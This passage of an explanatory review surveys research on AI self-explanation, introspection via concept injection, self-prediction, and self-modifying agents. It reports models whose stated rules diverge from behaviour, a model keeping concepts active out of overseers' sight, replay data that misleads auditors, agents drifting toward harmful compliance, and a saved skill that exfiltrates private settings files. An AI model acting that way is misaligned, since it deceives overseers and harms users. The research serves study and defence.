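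Li expects that training a model's explanations and behaviour to agree will make the model more predictable. A model that has to behave as its short explanations imply should come to rely on mechanisms that people can describe, and to behave more consistently across contexts. This resembles the idea that a network trained to predict itself becomes simpler, except that here the description has to make sense to a person.

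Li also expects such models to be easier to control. A user could ask a model to stop taking gender into account, and the model would change its internal procedure accordingly. She acknowledges that people can already give this instruction in a prompt, so her claim is that consistency training would make the model follow it more reliably. To test that, researchers would have to give the same instructions to models with and without the training.

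Li credits the researcher Sam Marks with the objection that training might disrupt the link between explanation and behaviour instead of changing behaviour through it. A model trained to state that it ignores suggestions might learn to say so while still following them. Li accepts that no method may be able to guarantee the link under every kind of training, but still considers it worth pursuing.

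### Labels that go out of date

Li also raises a problem for any system that is still learning. To train a model to explain its behaviour, researchers first record what it does and write correct explanations as labels. But the training can change the behaviour, so labels that were accurate at the start may become false. Li suggests generating new labels continuously, replacing them periodically, or keeping the old ones and hoping the behaviour doesn't change much.

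Labels about an agent's own competence or habits can become false when its policy changes. Roy and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their labels described the ducks. Whether the gavagai is in the red room, for example, does not depend on the agent's policy.

Another way to avoid it is to explain a frozen copy of the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a second copy to predict these results. It was exactly right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% for a copy without this training. On the harder task of predicting the effect of changing the model's internal activations, training raised the figure from 5.0% to 64.0%.

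These explanations describe the frozen model, however. If developers released the trained copy instead, its explanations might not fit its own behaviour.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens when the copy that learns to explain is also the one being explained. They recorded the model's original behaviour once and never updated the labels. Training minimised

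−log *p*(explanation | question) + λ · KL( original behaviour ‖ current behaviour )

where the second term penalises the model for changing its ordinary answers. With λ = 1, the behaviour still changed somewhat, so the researchers could look at cases where the old label was no longer true of the current model.

In most of these cases, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour instead of the label, which described its earlier behaviour. This happened 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% on requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role.

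Without the penalty, the pattern reversed and the explanations fitted the original model better. The model's behaviour also changed much more. During training on the questions with hints, its answers matched the original model's about 54% of the time without the penalty and 86% with it.

To find out how accurate labels need to be, the team generated new ones at every training step and deliberately made some of them wrong. Explanations tracked the model's current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but their accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. These errors were random, so the threshold may differ for systematic errors. The team also used labels from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with Qwen's own labels only 53% of the time. The explanations still fitted Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

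The most relevant experiment for an agent that keeps learning is one in which Guo and colleagues added new behaviour during the training. They taught the model answers to nonsense questions but gave it no labels explaining how hints affected those answers. It still correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. Its explanations also reflected changes in its behaviour caused by more realistic training data, such as sympathetic conversations that made it more inclined to agree with users.

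To look for a link between the model's explanations and its behaviour, the researchers copied activations from its processing of one question into its processing of another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects generally went in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation share some internal computation. It doesn't show that editing the explanation would change the behaviour, because the researchers changed the activations that both depend on.

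Guo and colleagues say that they don't yet fully understand when explanations keep up. Results from a test of different learning rates conflict with their account, and they trained and tested each model on a single type of question. The penalty may also suit an adaptive agent poorly, since it works by limiting how far behaviour changes. However, in the experiment with nonsense questions, the penalty applied only to the original questions, so the model was free to learn the new ones.

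Another approach is to create behaviours whose correct explanation is already known. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model to have particular behaviours, such as playing down medical problems. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes all these copies state what they have learned. The adapter also worked on models that had learned their behaviour in very different ways. In principle, developers could periodically attach such an adapter to an agent to check what it has learned, then remove it so that it doesn't affect the agent's ordinary behaviour.

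### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

When a model's explanation conflicts with its behaviour, developers can change either one. Suppose a model says it refuses to write discriminatory arguments but writes one when asked. Developers could train it to admit that it sometimes complies, which would make it more honest, or to refuse, as it says it does. Li and colleagues proposed the second option as a possible way to align models with human values, and Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Self-CTRL*.

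Their method prompts a model separately for an explanation and a behaviour, so that neither can directly influence the other. A scoring function φ measures how well the two agree, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score. Training can update the explanations, the behaviour or both.

In a simple test, the model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias. It could imitate the coins but often could not state their biases. Its behaviour reflected information that its reports lacked, which is the reverse of the problem with decoders. The researchers then rewarded the model for stating biases that predicted its own sequences. On coins they had left out of this training, the fit between stated and actual bias (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

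The main experiment concerned refusals by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote a short rule for each category of request, and a panel of language-model judges scored whether its responses followed the rule. Afterwards, another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried to predict which of 400 borderline requests the model would refuse, first without the rule and then with it. The gain from the rule is

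(accuracy with rule − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the rule raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, the gain would be 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A negative gain means that the rule made predictions worse. In a separate test, Gemini wrote new requests that the model ought to refuse according to its rule:

| What training updated | Refused requests that its rule implied it would refuse | Gain in predicting refusals | Success rate of harmful requests |
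|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | −0.09 | 15% |
| Explanations | 92% | 0.81 | Slightly reduced |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% |

Training the explanations made the model much easier to predict, which supports part of Li's case. Training the behaviour made the model safer, but its rules then misled Gemini more than before. Pres and colleagues point out that these rules were still vague, so different models could interpret them differently. Making a model's behaviour follow an explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will be predictable if the explanation is imprecise.

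It is also unclear how much the rules contributed to the change in behaviour. A comparison model, trained on judges' ratings of its responses without any stated rule, did slightly better on the requests that Gemini wrote. As the behaviour became safer, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Updating both explanations and behaviour kept this figure to 7%.

Unlike Roy and colleagues' work with the ducks, none of these tests involved changing a rule and checking whether the trained model then behaved differently. Developers who wanted a new behaviour from this method would have to retrain the model, so they could use it to correct a model between versions but not yet to steer one while it runs.

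Training for consistency can also make a model consistent without making its reports useful. A model that refuses everything and says so is perfectly consistent, so Pres and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary refusals. In early attempts, the model's rules often became just "be safe", which is hard to contradict but gives an overseer little idea of what the model will do. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so rarely that the training data contained little evidence of which requests it would refuse.

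Pres and colleagues expect the method to miss rare behaviours, because training compares explanations only with the behaviour it samples. They did not test it on requests designed to expose mismatches between explanations and behaviour. They also warn that the method could discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. An agent like the one in the playroom, which found its own ways of moving and gathering objects, might then have to give up some skill to remain explainable.

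## Whether language models' self-reports come from inside

A language model's statement about itself can be true even if it relies only on what an outsider could work out. For example, a model that says it tends to agree with users would not be introspecting if it had learned from its training data that language models do this, or if it had inferred the habit from its earlier replies. Researchers test for introspection by changing a model's internal state to see whether its report changes, or by checking whether the model has privileged access to itself.

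### Injecting a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The influence must stay inside the network, so a model that infers its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify. The model must also represent that it is in the state before it says so. Roy and colleagues had trained an agent to act on its reports, whereas Lindsey asked whether a model's reports depend on its internal states when the model has had no special training for the task.

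The method is called concept injection. Lindsey first recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words:

*v*(bread) = *a*(bread) − average of *a*(other words)

This leaves a pattern that roughly represents bread. The next step adds the pattern to the activations *h* at one layer while the model responds to an unrelated prompt:

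*h* → *h* + α*v*(bread)

The constant α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. In control trials, the model gets the same prompt without an injection.

To succeed, the model must give a coherent answer, say that it detects a thought and name the right concept. It must also report the detection before it mentions the concept, because an injection can make a model talk about the concept, and the model could then notice the concept in what it has already written. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer. Lindsey doesn't count such cases as successes.

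Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The other publicly released Claude models succeeded less often. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, although a true rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with that result. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, gave many false alarms. Newer Claude models have since replaced Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

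To test whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered no to, and found no increase in yes answers. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims a detection only as a way to bring up the concept. When the prompt allowed it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

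The result depended much more on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injection. Opus 4.1 also tended to add details that the experiment could not verify, such as describing an injected thought as "overly intense".

### Intended words and silent ones

Lindsey also tested whether models use introspection to recognise their own words. The model read a sentence and gave the word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked, Opus 4.1 usually said that the word was an accident. It more often said that it had meant the word if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence. Injecting an unrelated concept had a smaller effect, and injecting the matching concept after the replaced answer did not have a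 similar effect.

The model therefore drew on its earlier activations when judging what it had intended. But it also invented reasons why bread had come to mind, when the real reason was the injection. A self-report can depend partly on an internal state and still include a made-up explanation. Language agents may also make up explanations in their written retrospections.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for that word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. In most models, the representation stayed above its usual level even when they were told not to think about the word.

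In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the text. A model can therefore keep a concept active that an overseer who reads only the text would miss. Lindsey notes that this control may not require introspection, since a model could use the same mechanisms it uses to write about a topic on request. Keeping one word active is also far simpler than carrying out a hidden plan.

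### How detection works inside the network

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the detection of injected concepts in open models, mainly Google's Gemma3-27B. They injected 500 concepts and tracked the model's features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can measure separately.

They found a process with two stages. Soon after the injection layer, many features each respond to disturbances in a preferred direction. These features, which the team calls evidence carriers, together suppress "gate" features in later layers that otherwise push the model towards answering no. The model can report an injection once the gates are suppressed enough.

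To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the most important gates to their values from trials without an injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied gate values from injection trials into trials without one, the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

The model names the concept mostly through mechanisms in later layers, separate from those that detect it. To measure naming alone, the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, so it only had to say what the thought was about. Resetting the gates lowered its success rate at naming from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than for detection.

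The simplest sceptical explanation, that some injected patterns happen to point in a direction that makes the model output "yes", cannot fully explain its detection reports. If it could, reversing a pattern that triggers a report should stop the report. For 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, the team subtracted one concept's pattern from the other's and injected the result, then injected the reverse. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported a detection both times.

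Detection also depended on how developers had trained the model after its initial training on text:

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Released chat model | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Chat model with its refusal mechanism removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version often claimed to detect injections but couldn't tell whether there had been one. In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the better answers alone did not produce it, so the comparison seems to matter.

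Removing the refusal mechanism also raised the share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept, from 4.6% to 24.1%. The team's explanation is that chat models learn to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect. A small trained addition to the network's activations had an even larger effect, raising detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without causing false alarms. A model that reports nothing may therefore still hold the relevant information.

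The addition worked even when researchers injected the concept at a later layer, which suggests that it mainly strengthened mechanisms the model already had. But because the researchers had trained the addition on examples of correct reports, its success is better evidence of what training can bring out than of how often ordinary models introspect.

### Replications and objections

Other teams have found detection in open models, so the result isn't limited to Anthropic's models, but it depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and asked about it after the injection had stopped. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9%. In Llama-70B, however, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues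 found that such information lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A detection rate measured with one model and prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with another.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the experiment and studied the models' wrong guesses. They argue that models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it, and often guess a common word. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that separate mechanisms detect and name a concept. It also limits how useful a report would be, because an overseer who learns only that something is wrong still has to find out what.

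The model may also be responding to a mismatch with the text, because the injection makes the ordinary words of the prompt look improbable. Lederman and Mahowald found that this might explain some of the behaviour but not all. They also found evidence of introspection after controlling for a tendency to say yes.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but questions whether this is introspection. A model might represent its own state as unusual, or it might react to an irregularity and report it without representing anything about itself, as a spellchecker does when it flags an odd word. Only the first would meet Lindsey's fourth condition, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for it. The circuit that Macar and colleagues found doesn't show which of the two is happening, because a chain of features that detects irregularities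 could do either.

The same paper cautions against drawing conclusions from models trained specifically for the task. One fine-tuned Qwen model detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, but its training may have created a new mechanism for detecting them.

### Predicting oneself better than another model can

The second test requires no access to the network's internals. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reason that a model that can learn about itself by introspection should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has seen the same examples of that behaviour.

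Researchers asked models about short hypothetical responses. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

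| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Short responses by Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Short responses by GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Whether Llama's answer would change under pressure from the user | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model was better at predicting its own short responses, so the advantage cannot come from one model being more capable overall. More data didn't remove the advantage, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% in a separate test. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from another model, without any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%.

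Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked to predict a property of its response may simulate the response internally and then work out the property. This would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, since a network may be able to work out one word internally but probably not a whole story.

The third row of the table, which covers reactions to pressure such as a user asking "Are you sure?", shows no such advantage. Llama predicted its own reaction fairly well, but GPT-4o predicted it slightly better after training on the same kind of data. Accurate self-prediction is therefore not enough to show that a model introspects.

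A model might also predict itself well just because its predictor and its target are so similar. Two nearly identical models should predict each other well without access to each other's internal states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this by comparing models whose predictions are similar. In Lindsey's account of this criticism, a model had no advantage in predicting itself beyond what the similarity would explain. Lindsey prefers to call self-prediction "self-modelling" and to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states.

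### Self-prediction without an advantage

Later studies tested behaviours more varied and closer to ordinary use. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that looks for surprising responses to real users' requests and investigates their causes. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

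Each such experiment provides a question with a known answer, such as "If the inputs had different names, would your answer change?" Training on these questions improved the models' predictions about new cases, including on a kind of test absent from the training, in which a user states an opinion about a moral dilemma and the model predicts whether removing the opinion would change its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 9% of those where it didn't.

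To test for privileged access, the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then repeated this with examples of Llama's. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without being trained on either model's behaviour.

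Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models when asking whether a hint affected an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. Privileged access may depend on details of the test. Or models may first need to learn how they generally behave, which could take more data when the behaviours are varied. Internal simulation might explain some of the difference, since it should work best for short answers, but it doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage on questions about hints and pressure.

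Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) measured self-prediction more broadly in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. Their tasks include predicting whether an edit would change an answer, how often a response would have some feature, and which part of a prompt matters most. They score a model by how much it improves on a simple rule that ignores the particular example. If they scored plain accuracy instead, a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases could get 95% by always predicting no change.

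Even leading models made basic mistakes in predicting their own behavior. After the researchers added a misleading statement to a mathematics problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both had predicted that their answers wouldn't change. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use a function from a list of built-in functions, but the code did so in only one of five attempts.

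Reinforcement learning improved overall scores in three families of open models, and some of the gains carried over to other kinds of question. Training on longer conversations was less reliable, as it raised the benchmark scores of two of the models but lowered Qwen3-8B's.

Zeng and colleagues decline to call these gains introspection. When they compared models that had learned to estimate how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage at predicting themselves, but not consistently across pairs. The results suggest that a model can get better at describing itself by learning general patterns in how models behave. Those descriptions can still be useful, but a capable outside model could often provide them too.

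### Using and checking a report that is sometimes right

How much a report should change an overseer's mind depends on the false-alarm rate and how common the problem is. Suppose a model reports 20% of real disturbances and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. If half of all cases contain a disturbance, a positive report is right about 95% of the time. If only 1% of cases contain one, it is right about 17% of the time. A denial is weak evidence in either situation. When half of all cases contain a disturbance, a denial lowers the chance of one only from 50% to about 45%.

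An overseer could therefore treat positive reports as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't use denials to rule out a problem. The rates also have to come from tests with the same model and a similar prompt. To test a claim about internal states, overseers can inject known states and mix these trials with controls. But success at naming an injected concept, such as bread, would not show that the model can report its goals, because nobody has shown that both abilities use the same mechanism.

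Claims about the causes of behaviour are easier to check. In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model invented a file name, apparently because its instructions required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. If a model reported that the rule caused this, an overseer could run the request many times with and without the rule, since responses vary, and compare how often the model invents a name. If an agent has learned to act on its reports, the overseer can also edit a report and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

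To test whether a model's self-report adds anything an outsider couldn't infer, researchers can give another model the same conversation and compare its predictions with the self-report. This comparison is useful because a detailed explanation may be less useful than it looks. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weaker models predict that behaviour but misled stronger ones because the specific claims were often wrong.

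Tools for reading a network's activations cannot yet reliably replace running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools to help it predict whether edits would change Gemma's behaviour, but none improved its overall accuracy. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, raised accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference but lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

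Some self-reports can't be checked with a simple experiment. If a model says that it didn't suspect a test, or that it had no hidden aim, removing a sentence from the prompt may not show whether the report is true. Self-reports would also be most valuable in these cases. Lindsey suggests that interpretability research may need to focus on verifying what models say about themselves, since better introspection could also help a model deliberately misrepresent its internal states.

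Zeng and colleagues recommend treating even trained self-reports as advisory and checking them before acting on them. They add that accurate reports can help attackers as well as overseers. If a model correctly explains why it refused a harmful request, a user can rewrite the request to avoid that reason.

### What introspection implies about consciousness

The experiments concern functional introspection, the ability to detect and report an internal state. Philosophers distinguish between access consciousness, where information is available for reasoning and report, and phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Lindsey says the results could arguably be evidence for a form of access consciousness, but do not directly address whether the model has subjective experience.

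How much introspection matters depends on the theory of consciousness. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. Someone who drives a familiar road while thinking about something else may later realise that they were not aware of seeing much of it. Their vision was guiding the car, but under these theories it was not conscious because they did not suitably represent themselves as seeing. A language model that represented its own states in the right way would meet a condition that is necessary for consciousness under these theories, though perhaps not sufficient. Self-modelling is also central to the attention schema theory, which Farrell and colleagues drew on.

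One objection to higher-order theories is that they demand too much, since a newborn baby seems able to feel pain without thinking that it is in pain. Defenders can reply that the required representation may be much simpler than a thought in words. Another objection is that self-monitoring seems possible without experience. A computer can measure its own temperature and presumably feels nothing. Defenders can answer that only certain kinds of self-representation count, but then they have to say which kinds and why.

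Some of the models in Lindsey's study claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none. If a system represents itself as having a thought that doesn't exist, a higher-order theory of consciousness also has to explain whether the system has a conscious experience and, if so, of what. People can be wrong about their own mental states too, so the same problem arises for them.

Other theories give introspection a smaller role. If consciousness requires a biological brain, as some theories hold, introspection may be irrelevant to whether a language model is conscious. The interpretation of the results could depend on the mechanism behind them under both global workspace theory, which links consciousness to information being widely available within a system, and integrated information theory, which concerns how a system's parts affect one another. Lindsey also points out that researchers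 developed most theories of consciousness without considering how language models are built, and advises against strong conclusions.

A model's statements about its own consciousness are weak evidence either way, because training affects how readily it claims or denies inner states. Binder and colleagues suggest that introspective models might one day provide better evidence about whether they have feelings or desires, since their reports wouldn't depend entirely on their training data. But while researchers can score a report about an injected concept because they know which concept they injected, they have no comparable way to check a report of suffering.

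## What becomes harder to control when an agent shapes its own training

Tests of a model's self-reports measure how reliable those reports are in the version tested. An agent that keeps learning may soon behave differently from that version. If it also chooses what to learn from, its overseers can't know in advance which data will change it.

### How an agent's choices feed back into it

Let θₜ stand for everything about an agent that learning can change, including its network's weights, its memories and its self-model. At each step the agent selects some data *D*ₜ, and training on those data produces a changed agent:

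*D*ₜ ~ *q*( · | θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = *U*(θₜ, *D*ₜ)

The rule *q* gives the probability of selecting each piece of data, and the training procedure *U* changes the agent. The changed agent then selects the next data.

Some of these loops correct themselves. For example, training on a surprising memory usually reduces the error that made the agent select it, so the agent moves on to other memories. A loop can also reinforce itself, as when an agent chooses between exercises A and B in proportion to its past successes at each. Suppose it starts with one success at each exercise, and every later attempt succeeds. If it tries A first, the chance that it picks A next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second try at A raises it to 3/4.

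Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, A's share of the practice can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Even someone who knows the selection rule exactly can't predict at the start which exercise the agent will specialise in, but they could get a good idea from a record of its first hundred choices.

### Why the stored data can mislead an auditor

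Suppose a replay buffer holds 1,000 memories. Ten have a priority of 100 and the other 990 have a priority of 1. If the chance of selection is proportional to priority, the ten supply

(10 × 100) / (10 × 100 + 990 × 1) = 1,000 / 1,990 ≈ 50%

of the training data, although they make up only 1% of the buffer. An auditor who reads 100 memories picked at random will see one of the ten on average, and has about a 35% chance of seeing none. In a random sample of 100 entries from a log of what the agent actually trained on, about 50 would be one of those ten memories.

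Checking the current priorities may not help, because many replay methods lower a memory's priority as the agent learns from it. By the time of the audit, the ten memories could have ordinary priorities. The program may also have deleted them to make room.

### A language model that writes its own training text

An agent that replays memories can choose only among things that have happened to it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) went further by having a language model write its own training examples, a method they call SEAL.

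The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, a list of statements that follow from the passage. A program trains the model on the passage and these statements by adjusting a small set of added weights. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines the reward for the self-edit. In each of two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program tested each self-edit in three training runs, then trained the model to write self-edits more like the best one for each passage.

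| Training text | Accuracy on questions about a new passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's statements, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% |

Reinforcement learning clearly made the model's training text more useful. But SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 was about seven of the 974 questions, which is too small to show that a model can write better training text for itself than a stronger model can write for it.

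In another experiment, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. It decided how to vary the example puzzles, how large each weight update should be and how many times to go through the data. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its 40 training plans led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. With a plan designed by people, the model solved every puzzle. The team used only eight test puzzles, picked because the model could solve them with suitable settings. The result therefore shows that the model learned to choose settings, but it is weak evidence of how well the model can solve such puzzles in general.

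Because of the feedback loop in SEAL, a self-edit that helped one version of the model may not help the next. The team therefore had to score new self-edits on the current model instead of reusing old scores.

SEAL also has no reward for remembering. When the team updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added such a reward in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. Their model learned new passages and retained earlier ones better than a model trained in the usual way on one passage after another.

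For each passage, the model picks up to ten of its layers to update. The reward is its accuracy on the current passage minus a penalty for the average drop in accuracy on earlier ones. Because "each committed update changes the model that will choose future updates", Wang and colleagues train the starting model so that the whole series of later versions will choose well. The model tended to pick layers where changes had a large effect on its loss, which suggests that it had learned something about its own structure. In early experiments, training the model only on its best choices soon made it repeat a few lists of layers, like the agent that keeps returning to one exercise.

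### Four routes to misevolution

An agent can also become less careful as it gets better at its work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term misevolution for harmful change that results from an agent's own self-improvement. They looked for it in agents that update their model, their memory, their tools or their workflow, which is the sequence of steps that leads to an answer. The table gives one result for each route:

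| Route | System | Measure | Before | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero, 7B base model | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Agent using Qwen3-235B | Malicious software refused | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | AFlow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

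In Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding tasks and then tries to solve them. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on its own tasks, even when those tasks contained nothing openly harmful. In two training runs of 200 steps, the decline was gradual. Extra safety training restored only part of the safety that the Absolute-Zero model had lost. Another agent, SEAgent, operates a computer and builds new exercises from its failures. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterward it did neither.

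SE-Agent writes down strategies from its attempts at software problems. After three rounds, it carried out 20.6% of harmful coding requests, up from 0.6%. Instructing it to treat its memories as references and decide independently lowered the share to 13.1% and restored a little over a quarter of the lost refusals.

The researchers also wrote 40 short histories in which certain actions had earned good ratings, and gave them to leading models of the time as memories. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the pattern against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. None of the models did so without the memories. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Because the researchers designed the histories to encourage such mistakes, the figures show how easily memories can mislead a model, but not how often this would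 happen in ordinary use.

The team tested tools by giving agents two similar tasks in a row. An agent might write a tool for unpacking archives in the first task, then use it in the second on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases, and in slightly over half of these the tool itself was flawed. The test did not include agents that wrote a new tool for each task, so it doesn't show that reusing tools made agents less safe. The team suggested scanning new tools for flaws and checking them again before reuse, but did not try this.

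The table's figures for tools come from a separate test on 371 software samples containing hidden malicious code. Asking the agent to check for danger helped a lot, but it still accepted almost a third of the samples.

AFlow searches for a better way to combine several calls to a model. After 20 rounds on coding problems, it arrived at a workflow that writes three answers and merges them. The merging step tended to favor detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most dangerous. The share of harmful requests that the system carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. A safety instruction at the merging step lowered the share only to 77.5%.

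### Stronger evidence and a stronger remedy

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, repeated the memory test with seven models. The agents stored lessons only from harmless tasks, and the models' weights never changed, but all seven became less safe on all three safety tests. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the problem worse, and the agents showed no sign of recovering as they gained experience.

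The team also checked whether the longer input could be responsible. They removed the lessons and lengthened the system's general instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

| Model | Before learning | With lessons | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
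| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length therefore explains little of the effect. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lessons show the agent how to finish tasks but never when to decline one. In their earlier experiments, replacing lessons with irrelevant text often made no difference to an agent's success. The content seems to matter more for safety than for success, but this comparison doesn't fully settle the question because the replacement text was not presented as past experience. Perhaps any record of past successes would make an agent more willing to act.

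When the agents also stored examples of refusing harmful tasks, their safety declined much less. But they completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more effective remedy. It studies agents that save procedures, called skills, for later use. In one example, a user asks an agent to add a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup on a new computer. This request would be safe without the saved skill, but the agent follows the skill and sends out that person's private settings too.

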